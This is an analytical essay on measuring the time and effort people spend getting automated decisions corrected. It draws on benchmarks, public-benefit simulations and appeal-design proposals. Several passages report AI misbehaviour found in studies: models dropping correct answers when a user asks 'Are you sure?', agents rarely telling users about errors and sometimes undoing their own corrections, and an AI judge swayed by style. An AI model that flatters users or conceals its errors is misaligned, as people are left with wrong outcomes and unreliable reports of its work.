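Engineers have long combined how often a machine fails with how long it takes to repair. Availability, the share of time a machine works, is

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

A server that runs for 990 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 99% of the time. A server that fails ten times as often but takes one hour to repair has the same availability, though an engineer who looked only at the number of failures would consider it much worse.

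Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists recoverability as one of six dimensions of reliability and suggests measuring the time to detect and repair a failure. It calls the average success rate the least informative kind of evidence, partly because the rate hides how severe the failures are. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts repair time to groups of AI agents that work together. It divides recovery time into the time taken to detect a problem, choose a response and carry it out, and tests the measure in 200 simulated runs.

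However, the availability formula fits wrong decisions badly, because a server is either up or down for everyone, while an agency can keep running when some people go without money. An agency could instead calculate availability per person. Suppose everyone is due a year of payments. System A corrects 180 errors after a week each, System B corrects 30 after 60 days each, and the rest stand all year. People would receive the payments they were owed 99.8% of the time under A and 99.3% under B. Both figures look excellent because most people never have a problem, and neither shows that 70 people under B lost a year's money.

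The mean time to repair also has no finite value if some errors are never corrected. Engineers usually repair or replace a broken server, but a wrong refusal can stand permanently. It may go unnoticed, because a wrong refusal letter looks just like a correct one. Or's formal definition measures repair time from when the system detects a fault, which would leave out the months before a claimant realised that anything was wrong.

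The biggest difference from a server failure may be who does the repair. A company whose server fails loses business and pays its own engineers to fix it. An agency that wrongly refuses a claim may save money while the claimant does the unpaid work of correcting the error, so the agency has much less reason to reduce the repair time.

Reliability engineers divide failures by use, a method that applies better here. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when test cars from four companies left self-driving mode on Californian roads. The companies ranked differently by total events than by events per mile. An agency's yearly count of corrected errors is just as hard to interpret without the number of decisions, so the formula is calculated per 10,000 decisions.

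The cars also show that an apparent improvement may not be real. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly over time, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for how unevenly the events occurred, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. Wrong decisions can occur even more unevenly, since one bad data file may produce hundreds in a week. The burden may therefore drop from one year to the next only because no such file arrived.

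### One score or several figures

A single score would be easy to put in a contract or a league table, but it is hard to decide how many hours of someone's work, *w*, are as bad as one error left standing. In the version of the example with 500 mistaken letters, System A scores 1,200 + 20*w* and System B scores 640 + 70*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 11.2 hours, so A is better if *w* is higher and B is better if it is lower.

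No single value of *w* makes sense for every decision. Most people would surely spend more than 11 hours to recover a year's benefit, but few would spend that long to restore a deleted comment. Readers can choose their own *w* if the operator publishes hours and standing errors, but they have to accept the operator's choice if it publishes only the combined score.

A weighted score can obscure the burden of contesting errors if it gives that burden little weight. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Contestability Assessment Score from 0 to 1, which is a weighted sum of assessors' ratings of eight system properties. Explainability has a weight of 0.30, while ease of contestation, which covers matters such as fee waivers and response deadlines, has a weight of 0.07.

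One example applies the score to a system that helps a hospital's radiologists read chest X-rays. Patients have no formal way to appeal and can't start a challenge themselves, but the system still scores 0.551. Its rating of 2 out of 10 for ease of contestation contributes 0.014 to that total, and a 10 would have raised the total only to 0.607. In the scenario with the largest improvements, the total is 0.927, but openness to contestation contributes twice as much as before although its listed rating hasn't changed. At least one of those entries must be wrong, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the total.

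The score covers features that a count of hours would miss, such as protection from retaliation. But it relies on a self-assessment questionnaire about what a system offers, and doesn't record how long people spend using the system. A system could have forms in ten languages and a fee waiver and still take people 12 hours per correction.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful compromise for AI agents. It defines twelve metrics in four groups and averages three of the groups (consistency, predictability and robustness) into an overall score. It treats the fourth, safety, as a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average.

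Standing errors could have the same role in a measure of the burden. A contract might set a maximum number per 10,000 decisions, and only systems within that limit would be compared on hours spent. The figures would then be the error rate, standing errors, hours spent on wrong decisions, hours spent answering mistaken requests, and the median and 90th-percentile time to correction. These would fit on one page, with breakdowns by group on the next.

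### Whose time a food-benefit simulation counts

Evaluations of AI in public services already assign a monetary value to some people's time. From October 2027, a 2025 US law will make states pay part of the cost of SNAP food assistance if their payment error rate is 6% or more. That rate is overpayments plus underpayments, as a percentage of the benefits issued. States can lower it by having experienced staff check cases before benefits are paid. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates three ways to direct these checks.

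The study considers three ways to find errors. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and staff search the riskiest for mistakes. In the second, a language model reads the case files and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. The third combines the two. The study assumes the language model's accuracy instead of testing it on real files. It starts with errors that government auditors had found in past cases, and assumes that the model would flag 80% of those visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right. Checking a flag takes a reviewer 5 minutes, while an unaided check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes.

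Of the 27 jurisdictions with error rates of 6% or more, combined review brought 26 below the threshold. In jurisdictions where risk scores alone could also do this, they typically cost about seven times as much. Combined review kept its advantage when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, though the advantage still depends on AI performing roughly as assumed.

This comparison counts only reviewers' time as a cost, priced at $40 an hour before federal reimbursement. It leaves out the one-time cost of building the tools and the time caseworkers spend correcting the errors reviewers find. Leaving out correction time is reasonable for comparing the methods if a given error takes equally long to fix whichever method finds it. Applicants' time isn't priced either. The data cover only households that were receiving benefits and that auditors had found eligible, so the simulation excludes families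 wrongly refused food assistance.

The time a state's budget leaves out could easily exceed the time it counts. Suppose a state's reviewers check 100,000 AI flags at 5 minutes each, which takes about 8,300 hours and costs roughly $333,000. Suppose also that 20,000 of the flags are false. If reviewers write to the applicant about a quarter of these and dismiss the rest, and each applicant contacted spends two hours finding documents, applicants spend 10,000 hours proving that nothing was wrong. The quarter and the two hours are guesses, but if they are right, the budget leaves out more than half of the total time.

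Counting applicants' time might not change which method is best. Staff who search risky cases without AI may also ask for extra documents, perhaps more often, because they don't know what they are looking for. Accurate flags could also get people the right amount sooner. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the simulation measures none of this and recommends that real trials record processing times, applicants' documentation burdens and their access to the correct benefit. A state could start by asking everyone who is sent a document request how long it took to answer.

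## Could benchmarks include the burden?

Chohlas-Wood's simulation at least includes reviewers' time, and its results depend on how long each review takes. When staff time per AI flag rose from 5 minutes to 10, the cost of checking cases by risk score alone fell from about seven times that of combined review to 4.2 times. Ordinary benchmarks don't include human time. A few tests score AI by the work of fixing its mistakes, though they mostly count work done by professionals or users.

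### Counting edits in machine translation

By 1994, translation researchers were counting the keystrokes a person needed to correct a machine's output, a job they call post-editing. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defined a measure of this work that is still in use.

The simpler version compares the machine's translation with one that a person wrote beforehand. It counts the fewest edits that would make the two identical, then divides that number by the number of words in the human version. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a phrase. In one example, the human version is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". The machine's version is "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Matching them takes four edits: moving "this week",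 replacing two words to turn "the Saudis" into "Saudi Arabia", and inserting "American". The human version has 13 words, so the edit rate is 4/13, or 31%.

That overstates the problem, because the machine's sentence lacks only one word. For the human-targeted edit rate, an editor therefore corrects the machine's sentence with as few changes as possible, until it is fluent and has the right meaning. Here the editor would presumably just insert "American", which gives a rate of 1/13, or about 8%.

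Snover and colleagues tried this on 100 Arabic sentences translated by two systems, and the average rate fell from 49.6% to 33.5%. The human-targeted rate correlated at 0.63 with people's judgements of quality, higher than the 0.48 correlation between two sets of judgements. But each sentence took an editor 3 to 7 minutes, and editors needed coaching to keep their changes few, because without it they tended to paste in a finished translation.

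The score also depends on who does the editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), experts in language technology had an edit rate more than ten points higher than translators. The translators were probably used to guidelines that discourage unnecessary changes. A measure of the burden of correction would also vary with the person making the corrections, since a claimant who knows the system needs fewer attempts than one who doesn't.

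Despite this, the measure became part of official testing. *Edit Distance* (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, 2006) describes two trials that NIST ran to prepare for the formal evaluations of GALE, a US research programme on translation. NIST used the trials to study how closely editors agreed.

An edit count can still be a poor guide to effort. *Time Is Effort* (2025), which applies the idea to grammar-checking tools, separates technical effort (the edits themselves) from cognitive effort and time. *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) calls the edit rate an indirect indication of effort and notes that researchers can measure minutes per word directly. A translator might spend ten minutes confirming that the date in a contract is wrong, then change one digit. Correcting a benefit record may likewise mean changing one field after months of letters. Evaluators also can't easily infer effort from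 existing quality scores, because *DivEMT* (2022) found that automatic scores correlated poorly with it.

### What GDPval charges for a failed draft

In 2025, OpenAI added review and rework to a test of professional tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts to compare the models' work with that of human professionals. Their cost analysis covers 220 of the tasks. It imagines an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

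*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)·*H*

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review the draft, *H* the time the expert would need alone, and *w* the share of drafts that graders preferred to the human version. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred 39% of its drafts. The expected time was therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

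GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert when only the model's own time was counted. Once review and rework were included, the expert finished only 1.12 times as fast with its help as without it. The older GPT-4o slowed the expert to 0.87 times the normal speed. Asking GPT-4o for new drafts until one was good enough would have more than doubled the time.

The formula assumes that the expert throws away every failed draft and starts again. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) relaxes this, letting the repair of a failed draft take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo. GPT-5's speed-up could then be anywhere between 1.12 and 3.56 times, so the result depends mostly on how long repairs take, which GDPval didn't measure. Today's models are much better than GPT-5, and their drafts should need less redoing. But even a model that produced perfect drafts instantly could make the expert at most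 3.7 times as fast, because the review alone takes 109 minutes.

GDPval also assumes that the expert's review is perfect, and this assumption matters more for the burden of correction. If the expert misses an error, it reaches a client, patient or claimant, but the calculation doesn't count it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Graders classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and insults to customers.

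Missed errors could cancel a saving of this size. At 44 minutes per task, GPT-5 would save experts about 73 hours over 100 tasks. If the tasks were letters deciding people's claims, the reviewer missed a mistake in five of them, and each person affected spent 15 hours getting it corrected, those people would spend 75 hours in total. The five mistakes and 15 hours are invented, but GDPval's reported speed-up would be the same whatever those numbers were.

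Later work has replaced some of the assumptions with measurements. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses GDPval's tasks and records how long experts spend when they work with AI, including setup, monitoring, review and correction. Different people did the tasks with and without AI, so differences between them may explain some of the difference in time. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields, publishes a cost per task for each model and could add a column for human repair time. OpenAI's *LifeVal* is closer to the affected person's situation because it tests how well AI helps people with everyday tasks, including government paperwork. Adding a set of appeals would show how much of a claimant's work an AI helper can take over.

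### Repair work passed to colleagues

In GDPval's hypothetical scenario, the same expert asks for the draft and fixes it. In an office, the person who asks for it may send it on without fixing it. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees in September 2025 about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month. About 40% of it came from colleagues at the same level, and 18% went from staff to their managers.

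The survey is weak evidence of how much repair work AI creates, because recipients had to recognise that something was made with AI and decide for themselves that it was useless. People also sent each other bad reports before chatbots existed, so only a comparison with work done without AI could show how much repair work AI has added.

Accounting Today also collects polls by software companies, which have an interest in how their customers see the problem. Workday estimates that correcting and rewriting AI output takes up 37% of the time AI saves. Sage found that 48% of finance professionals spend at least 15 hours a week on verification, and 19% spend more than 30. Thirty hours is most of a working week, so some respondents may have included checks they would have made without AI.

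Workslop resembles the burden of correction in that one person saves time and another has to fix the errors. But an employee who gets a bad report can usually send it back to its author and ask what it was supposed to say, whereas someone who receives a wrong decision letter may not even be able to find out who or what wrote it.

### Correcting an answer

Benchmarks of dialogue come closer to an appeal, because they test what happens after someone objects. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) varied how much information the objection contained. They took answers to 500 difficult questions, many about software or mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer, such as reversing a condition or deleting the part of a database command that protects active users' accounts. Gemini 3 Flash and a second model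 then tried to improve the answers, with different amounts of simulated feedback.

| What the user says | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, the much smaller model, the paper's text gives lower figures at the two ends (42.7% and 77.9%), but the pattern is the same. Users of the weaker model have to do far more of the work themselves. Spelling out the solution raises Qwen's success rate by about 32 percentage points, compared with 9 for Gemini.

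To turn this into a measure of the user's effort, the researchers would need to know how much work each kind of feedback takes. Anyone can type "that's wrong" in a few seconds, but working out the correct database command could take an afternoon. They could time real people trying to write each kind and report the minutes of user work per corrected error.

The study also found a problem with scoring corrections automatically. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the error, then asked an AI judge which answer was better. For Gemini's answers, the judge chose the corrected one 55% of the time in the planted-error test and 34% of the time with feedback from real conversations. Improvements in style seem to have affected its choices. It would be safer for a benchmark of appeals to check the outcome directly, for instance whether the payment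 has restarted.

Users can be wrong too, and a model that changes its answer after every objection will lose correct answers. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested five models on about 5,100 maths problems, roughly half of them impossible to answer. After each answer, a simulated user objected by asking "Are you sure?", asking the same about the specific answer, or suggesting that it should be 36, which was never correct.

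When GPT-4o got a solvable problem wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer more than 70% of the time, however the user objected. A DeepSeek model initially answered 95% of these problems correctly. It corrected 62% to 70% of its mistakes when challenged, but kept only 57% of its correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" Over 1,000 solvable problems, a user who always asked that question would lose about 410 correct answers and fix about 30 wrong ones. A system can therefore have a high correction rate because it readily changes its answers, whether or not they were wrong.

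Newer models have surpassed all of these, and some of the results rest on very few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got only about 50 of the solvable problems wrong. The design also stops after one objection, so it can't measure persistence. To do that, it would need to let the user keep trying, support the objection with evidence such as a worked solution, and eventually give up.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 cases from a Chinese AI assistant's logs, all from sessions in which a user had given negative feedback, and had seven current assistants write a new reply. A model trained on users' preferences judged that 42.9% of the new replies would satisfy the user. The rate was 54.8% where the original problem was a factual error and 53.1% where the assistant had misunderstood the request, but about a third where the original reply had been too long or badly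 formatted.

A single average would hide which problems users are likely to have to raise again. A repair rate for one new reply also leaves out the work the user had already done. In about 40% of the logged cases, the user had tried to repair the conversation. The benchmark could count those attempts and any more the user needed to get a good enough reply.

In a separate test, Hong and colleagues let simulated users decide after each reply whether to continue the conversation or leave. Depending on the assistant, 31% to 41% of conversations were resolved, yet the simulated users abandoned only 1.6% to 4.7%. Hong and colleagues caution that some patterns in how the conversations ended may come from the simulator's rules for stopping. Real people would probably give up more often if most of their conversations went unresolved.

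### Undoing an action

An AI agent's error can do harm before the user notices it, for example by paying a bill twice, whereas a wrong answer in a chat does no harm until somebody relies on it. *SecondChance*, published in November 2026, collects 129 errors that agents made while attempting tasks in settings such as telecoms, banking and personal apps. For each error, the test software restores the situation just after it happened, and another agent takes over. In different runs, the new agent is given no help, told that something went wrong, told where the error is, or given a plan for repairing it. Twelve models produced 5,760 of these continuations.

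Complete recovery means correcting the error, damaging nothing else and finishing the task. In most tasks with a simulated user, the agent must also tell that user about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely 16% of the time without help and 27% of the time with a plan. Much of the damage would not have shown up in ordinary task scores. In one setting, 40 of the 84 runs that counted as successful left the original error in place.

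For most models, learning that an error existed, or even where it was, made almost no difference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a bare "wrong" helps, but their models were rewriting a text they already had. These agents had to work out which of several permitted actions would reverse a change in someone's account, which is more like handling an appeal. If the same holds for automated caseworkers, a claimant who can say only that a decision is wrong will not get most of them to correct it.

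*SecondChance* also measures the number of agent calls per complete recovery, counting the calls in failed runs. With a plan, and on definitely fixable errors from two of the settings, the result was 21 calls for GPT-6.1-sol, 27 for Gemma-4-31B, 391 for Qwen3-235B and 415 for Llama-3.3-70B. Including failed runs makes this a better model for measuring the burden than an average over successes, for the same reason that the formula for hours per 10,000 decisions includes people who give up.

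Some corrections didn't last. Among the runs with a plan, the agent corrected the error at some point in 168, but later undid the correction in 18 of those. Even when the test software made the correction, agents undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A claimant has the same problem when false wages are corrected but return with the next month's data.

The benchmark doesn't count the work of getting an error corrected. The test software tells the agent that there is an error, where it is and how to fix it, whereas a real customer charged for roaming on the wrong phone line would have to spot the charge, find the bill and explain it. The researchers could give the simulated user only the bill, and record how much that user had to find out and say before the agent fixed the error. The amount would depend heavily on whether the agent disclosed the error, because otherwise the user would have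 to discover it alone. In the telecom and banking tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan, but no other model did so in more than 6%.

### The same model behind a different form

All of these tests measure how a model responds to correction, but in a deployed system much of the burden comes from forms, staffing and rules. HMRC cut the work of proving eligibility for Child Benefit when it let parents confirm their details by phone. The software that had matched their names to flight records could have scored the same on a benchmark before and after.

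A benchmark could include some of this burden by testing a model together with the office's rules. The rest, such as how long callers wait for an answer, has to be measured on the service itself. The two designs below take these approaches, but as far as the sources here show, nobody has built either for public decisions.

### A simulated appellant

In the first design, one AI system plays a claimant and another plays the caseworker. The caseworker has the office's actual rulebook, its list of acceptable documents and a copy of its software filled with invented records. The caseworker has just made a known mistake, such as stopping a woman's benefit because of someone else's wages.

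The claimant starts with only what a real one would have, which is the decision letter and the facts of her own life. She is limited to, say, twelve messages and four documents. Researchers would assign each document a time in minutes, based on how long real people take to get it. A bank statement might take ten minutes and a letter from a former employer three hours, and for some claimants the employer would have closed down.

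Half the cases should contain no error, so that a caseworker can't do well by reversing everything. The designers should also try to establish before the test whether each error can be fixed. *SecondChance* did this by carrying out repairs in advance. It found a working fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 had none and could not settle the other 57. If the rulebook allows no way to correct an error, the failure is due to the rules, and no model could have avoided it.

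The test would report:

- the share of errors corrected within the budget;
- messages, documents and estimated minutes per corrected error, including those spent on failed attempts;
- correct decisions wrongly reversed;
- whether the arrears were paid, and whether the correction survived the next month's data.

Checking the outcome needs some care. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited evaluations of software that repairs code, and explained that a repair can pass every test used to produce it and still be wrong. A test can also reject a good repair because it differs from the expected one. Similarly, a caseworker might restart the benefit but leave the false wages on file, and the scoring should catch this. If the caseworker properly clears the claimant with a record the designers hadn't thought of, the scoring should accept it.

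This design could also help show whether a heavy burden comes from the model or the institution. Suppose researchers run two models under two rulebooks, with 100 errors in each run. The numbers are invented, and the hours are averages per error.

| | Office asks for one document | Office asks for four |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 corrected, 1.5 hours | 60 corrected, 6 hours |
| Model B | 80 corrected, 2 hours | 50 corrected, 7 hours |

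Model A is better under both rulebooks, but an agency would help claimants far more by keeping Model B and dropping three documents than by buying Model A without dropping them.

The main bias is that simulated people don't tire. They don't run out of phone credit, lose letters or put off opening them because they are frightened. A simulated appellant appeals every time, although most Medicare Advantage denials go unappealed. Researchers would have to add abandonment using rates observed in real services. If one claimant in ten gives up at each request for more information, 81% are left after two requests and 53% after six. Researchers could use the simulation to count the requests fairly well even if they couldn't use it to predict who would stop.

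Simulated appellants are also likely to write clearer letters than many real ones. If the same model plays both appellant and caseworker, the caseworker may interpret the letters more accurately than it would a real person's. To reduce these problems, designers could give some appellants poor spelling or the wrong idea of why their money stopped, and use models from different companies for the two roles. They would also need to replace the cases regularly, because an operator could train its caseworker on the published ones.

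The ethical limits are fairly loose because no real person loses money. The files must be invented, or altered enough that nobody can recognise the people in them. Fraudsters may learn from the transcripts which story persuades a caseworker to reverse a correct decision, so some transcripts may have to stay private. An agency could misuse a good result as a reason to remove its human reviewers, although the test does not measure how people who avoid computers would cope.

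### Errors planted in a live service

A seeded-error test plants known errors in a real system and records what it takes to get them fixed. An agency might recruit 50 volunteers who already receive a benefit and, with their consent, put a false wage record in each person's file. The volunteers would then try to get the record corrected through the ordinary letters, forms and phone lines. Case staff would know that the agency runs such tests but not which cases are tests.

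This would replace the simulation's guesswork with measurements. Volunteers would keep a diary of their hours, and the agency's logs would add the calls, the documents and every stage of appeal. The test would record when each error took effect, when the agency fully reversed it, and which errors the agency never corrected. It would also catch failures that nobody wrote into a rulebook, such as a scanner that loses every second page.

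Fifty cases would give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the agency corrected 40 of the errors, the estimated rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. The individual histories might be more useful than this rate. If 20 volunteers got stuck waiting for a letter from a former employer, the agency would know what to change first.

Volunteers would still differ from the people who usually have to correct errors. They know that a mistake is coming and that it isn't their fault, and they may be paid to persist. The agency could reduce the first problem by telling them only that an error might appear in the next six months. It could then measure how many noticed the error and how long they took. The abandonment rate would still be too low, because volunteers have promised to take part and don't face eviction while they wait.

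The ethical limits are much tighter here. Volunteers must not lose money they need, so a separate fund should pay them the usual amount on the usual day. This removes the hardship that makes a real error so difficult to fight, but leaving it in would be indefensible. Some errors should never be planted, including refusals of medical care, accusations of fraud and matches in police files. An independent team should list every false record, stop these records from reaching credit agencies or other departments, and be able to remove any of them the same day.

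Volunteers should send only genuine documents about their own lives. The planted error is in the agency's records, so they don't need to forge anything. The agency should not use the results to discipline individual clerks, both because staff deserve some protection and because clerks would soon start looking for test cases. Volunteers would also take places in a queue that other people need. Fifty volunteers making four calls each would add 200 calls, so the agency should spread them out.

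People in poor health or in debt are the most likely to struggle with a real appeal and the hardest to include safely in a test. Advice charities could help recruit some of them, with someone on hand to end the test as soon as it caused distress. Leaving them out would make the service look easier to use than it is.

The live test could also show how far to trust the simulated one. Hong and colleagues checked their simulated users against 150 real conversations before relying on them. An agency could likewise run the volunteers' 50 cases through its simulation. If the simulated appellants needed three contacts where the volunteers needed nine, the simulation would leave out most of the work.

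## What could go wrong if the burden became a target?

Most published figures would come from an operator's ordinary records, not from planted-error tests, where staff can't easily cheat because they don't know which cases are tests. If a contract or a minister rewarded a lower average burden, managers could lower the recorded figure without saving anyone any work.

### Four ways to flatter the average

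In this invented example, an agency stops 150 payments, 100 of them wrongly. Eighty of the wrong decisions are simple, and each takes the affected person an hour's work and 10 days to get corrected. The other 20 are hard and take ten hours and 90 days each. Nobody gives up, so the averages are 2.8 hours and 26 days. Each row of the table changes one thing in the example.

| What the agency does | What improves | What exposes it |
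|---|---|---|
| Adds a long form that makes all 20 people with hard cases give up | Hours per corrected error fall from 2.8 to 1 | Errors left standing rise from 0 to 20 |
| Closes hard cases after 30 and 60 days and makes people apply again | Days per case fall from 26 to about 19 | Cases per person rise from 1 to 1.4 |
| Relabels the hard cases as "enquiries" | Hours per appeal fall from 2.8 to 1 | Appeals fall to 80, but 100 people still contest a decision |
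| Restores every payment on request | Hours per corrected error fall to a few minutes | Correct decisions reversed rise from 0 to 50 |

An outside auditor should recheck a random sample of refusals to find uncorrected errors, and a sample of reversals to find any that were mistaken, because an agency could easily judge its own decisions to be right.

An agency can also leave its hard cases open, which keeps them out of any average for closed cases. To avoid this problem, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), a study of US federal courts, reports the share of cases that ended within a set window, such as 180 days, counting only cases that began at least that long ago. An agency that leaves hard cases open would lower this share. This measure is easier to explain than a survival curve, but a short window doesn't show how long the slowest cases take.

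### Friction as a filter

Some friction in correcting errors may be worth keeping. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that a welfare programme can do more good if claiming is unpleasant. Suppose a payment is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another, and the office can't tell them apart. An ordeal that reduces each claimant's wellbeing by 11 units deters the second person, while the first still gains 89. The office can then pay more to the people who need it.

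The same reasoning could apply to appeals. Suppose £1,000 is at stake, and someone with a strong case has a 90% chance of winning while someone with a weak case has a 10% chance. An appeal is worth £900 to the first person and £100 to the second. If appealing costs each of them £150 in time and effort, only the person with the strong case will appeal.

But this works only if the burden doesn't fall mainly on people with strong cases. If illness makes appealing as bad as losing £950 for someone with a strong case, she will stay away, while a healthy person with a weak case, for whom it is as bad as losing £50, will appeal. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the people a programme is meant for.

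An experiment in Indonesia supports part of their argument. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) compared villages where people had to apply for a cash benefit with villages where officials visited and automatically enrolled anyone who qualified. Both groups faced the same asset test, but recipients were much poorer in the villages where people had to apply. Increasing the distance applicants had to travel had no further effect on who was selected. A small hurdle may therefore be useful even if a larger one does not improve selection further.

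Evidence from American disability benefits suggests that making it harder to apply can deter people who qualify more than people who don't. Deshpande and Li (2019) found in *Who Is Screened Out?* that when a Social Security office closed, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10% but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. Suppose 100 people would have applied and 50 would have succeeded. After a closure, 90 apply and 42 succeed. If the closure affected only who applied, eight of the ten people it deterred would have qualified, compared with half of all applicants. Some of the fall in recipients may instead come from people who still applied but had less help with the form.

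In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the economic model behind the ordeal argument can also predict this opposite result. It does so if applying takes mental effort instead of time, because people with lower ability then find it harder to apply. Much of the burden of correction is mental effort, such as working out what a letter means or which record is wrong.

AI has made it easier to sue without a lawyer, which provides another test of the argument. The share of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts that involved a self-represented party was about 11% for years, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. If the difficulty of writing a complaint had mainly kept out weak cases, the new cases should do worse than the earlier ones. Shah and Levy looked at self-represented cases that ended within 180 days and found little change. Judges dismissed about 60% before AI tools arrived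 and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from 20% to 23%.

The old barrier therefore seems to have kept out strong and weak cases alike. But AI may have made weak complaints look better, which would hide a fall in quality. Self-represented people won outright in under 1% of these cases in both periods, so a modest change in how many deserved to win would be hard to detect. Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it was unclear whether people were getting more justice in any substantive sense.

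Even if friction is a poor way to screen out unfounded challenges, an operator can't accept every challenge. HMRC concluded that 38% of the Child Benefit claimants whose payments it suspended were ineligible. If it had restored every payment on request, about 9,000 families it found ineligible would have kept the benefit, at a cost of roughly £13 million a year even if each had only one child. On a platform, easy reversals may harm other users, who could, for instance, lose money to a scam advert that the platform has restored.

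An operator can reduce the burden by asking people for less proof or by gathering the proof itself. Asking for less proof makes it easier for people with bad cases to win, which was the concern about letting parents confirm their eligibility by phone. This need not happen when the operator gathers the proof. A good check of payroll records can confirm that a parent is eligible without the parent having to do anything, and it doesn't help ineligible parents.

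### Who appeals, and what appeals add

Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* raises a different objection, that a right to appeal can make an automated system less fair. One of its examples is the computer-estimated grades that replaced some school exams in 2020. Families with more money and know-how are more likely to appeal, and they may win even when the low grade was right.

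Suppose a grading program marks 100 students too low, half of them at rich schools and half at poor ones. Forty students at rich schools appeal and win, but only ten at poor schools do. The appeals correct half the errors, but 40 of the 50 students whose grades are still too low are at poor schools. If reviewers also raise 60 grades that were already right, the number of wrong grades rises from 100 to 110.

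In this example, appeals add errors overall only if reviewers wrongly raise more than 50 grades, so the result depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. The essay cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This is a serious concern if the reviewer has only a different hunch about the same facts, but much less so if the appeal supplies a fact the algorithm never had, such as a ferry ticket.

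The objection about inequality is harder to answer. Abolishing appeals wouldn't help the students at poor schools, because the ten who won their appeals would lose their corrections too. But if students compete for a fixed number of university places, every false upgrade may take a place from someone else, and the students who didn't appeal could end up worse off than if nobody had.

People with money can also pay someone else to deal with the burden. Jordan's *Agents for the few, queues for the many* describes how middle-class Brazilians hire *despachantes*, who handle official paperwork for them. If more rich people hired such help, the average hours per correction would fall even though nothing had improved for anyone else. An operator would need to break its figures down by income, or at least by neighbourhood, to notice this.

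### Correcting everyone with the same error

Psyche's alternative is a right to a system that works well overall, which auditors or an ombudsman, rather than individuals, would enforce. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) similarly argues for using complaints to find problems that affect many people. It recommends better statistics on what people ask for and an improved ombudsman who can support collective fixes.

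An agency could record why it reversed each decision and, when the same reason comes up several times, search its files for other decisions with the same fault. It could correct the clear cases without waiting for an appeal, and then write to the people whose cases are doubtful.

Suppose a faulty data file leads to 1,000 wrong decisions, and 70 people appeal successfully after six hours' work each. They spend 420 hours, and 930 errors remain. If the agency instead searches its files after the first five successful appeals and finds and corrects the other errors, people spend about 30 hours and no errors remain. The agency would get credit for the search if it were measured on remaining errors, but not if it were measured on average hours per appeal, which is six in both cases.

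The search works only if the errors have something in common that the agency can look for. An agency couldn't use payroll records to clear self-employed parents, and no search would show that one mortgage applicant paid off a car loan last year. Correcting cases in bulk can also let off people the system had rightly caught, as probably happened in Michigan. Agencies often learn of a fault from complaints, so they would still need an appeals process that people can use.

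Agencies may also not want to look for errors. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) notes that officials often have more reason to defend an automated system than to expose its weaknesses, even as evidence of harm builds up. Robodebt's managers lost hundreds of cases over the same calculation and went on using it. An ombudsman with the power to order a search for errors would not have to rely on agencies being willing to look.

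### Cheaper appeals and longer queues

Anyone with a chatbot can now produce a legal-sounding appeal in a minute. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for public services under strain as a result. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

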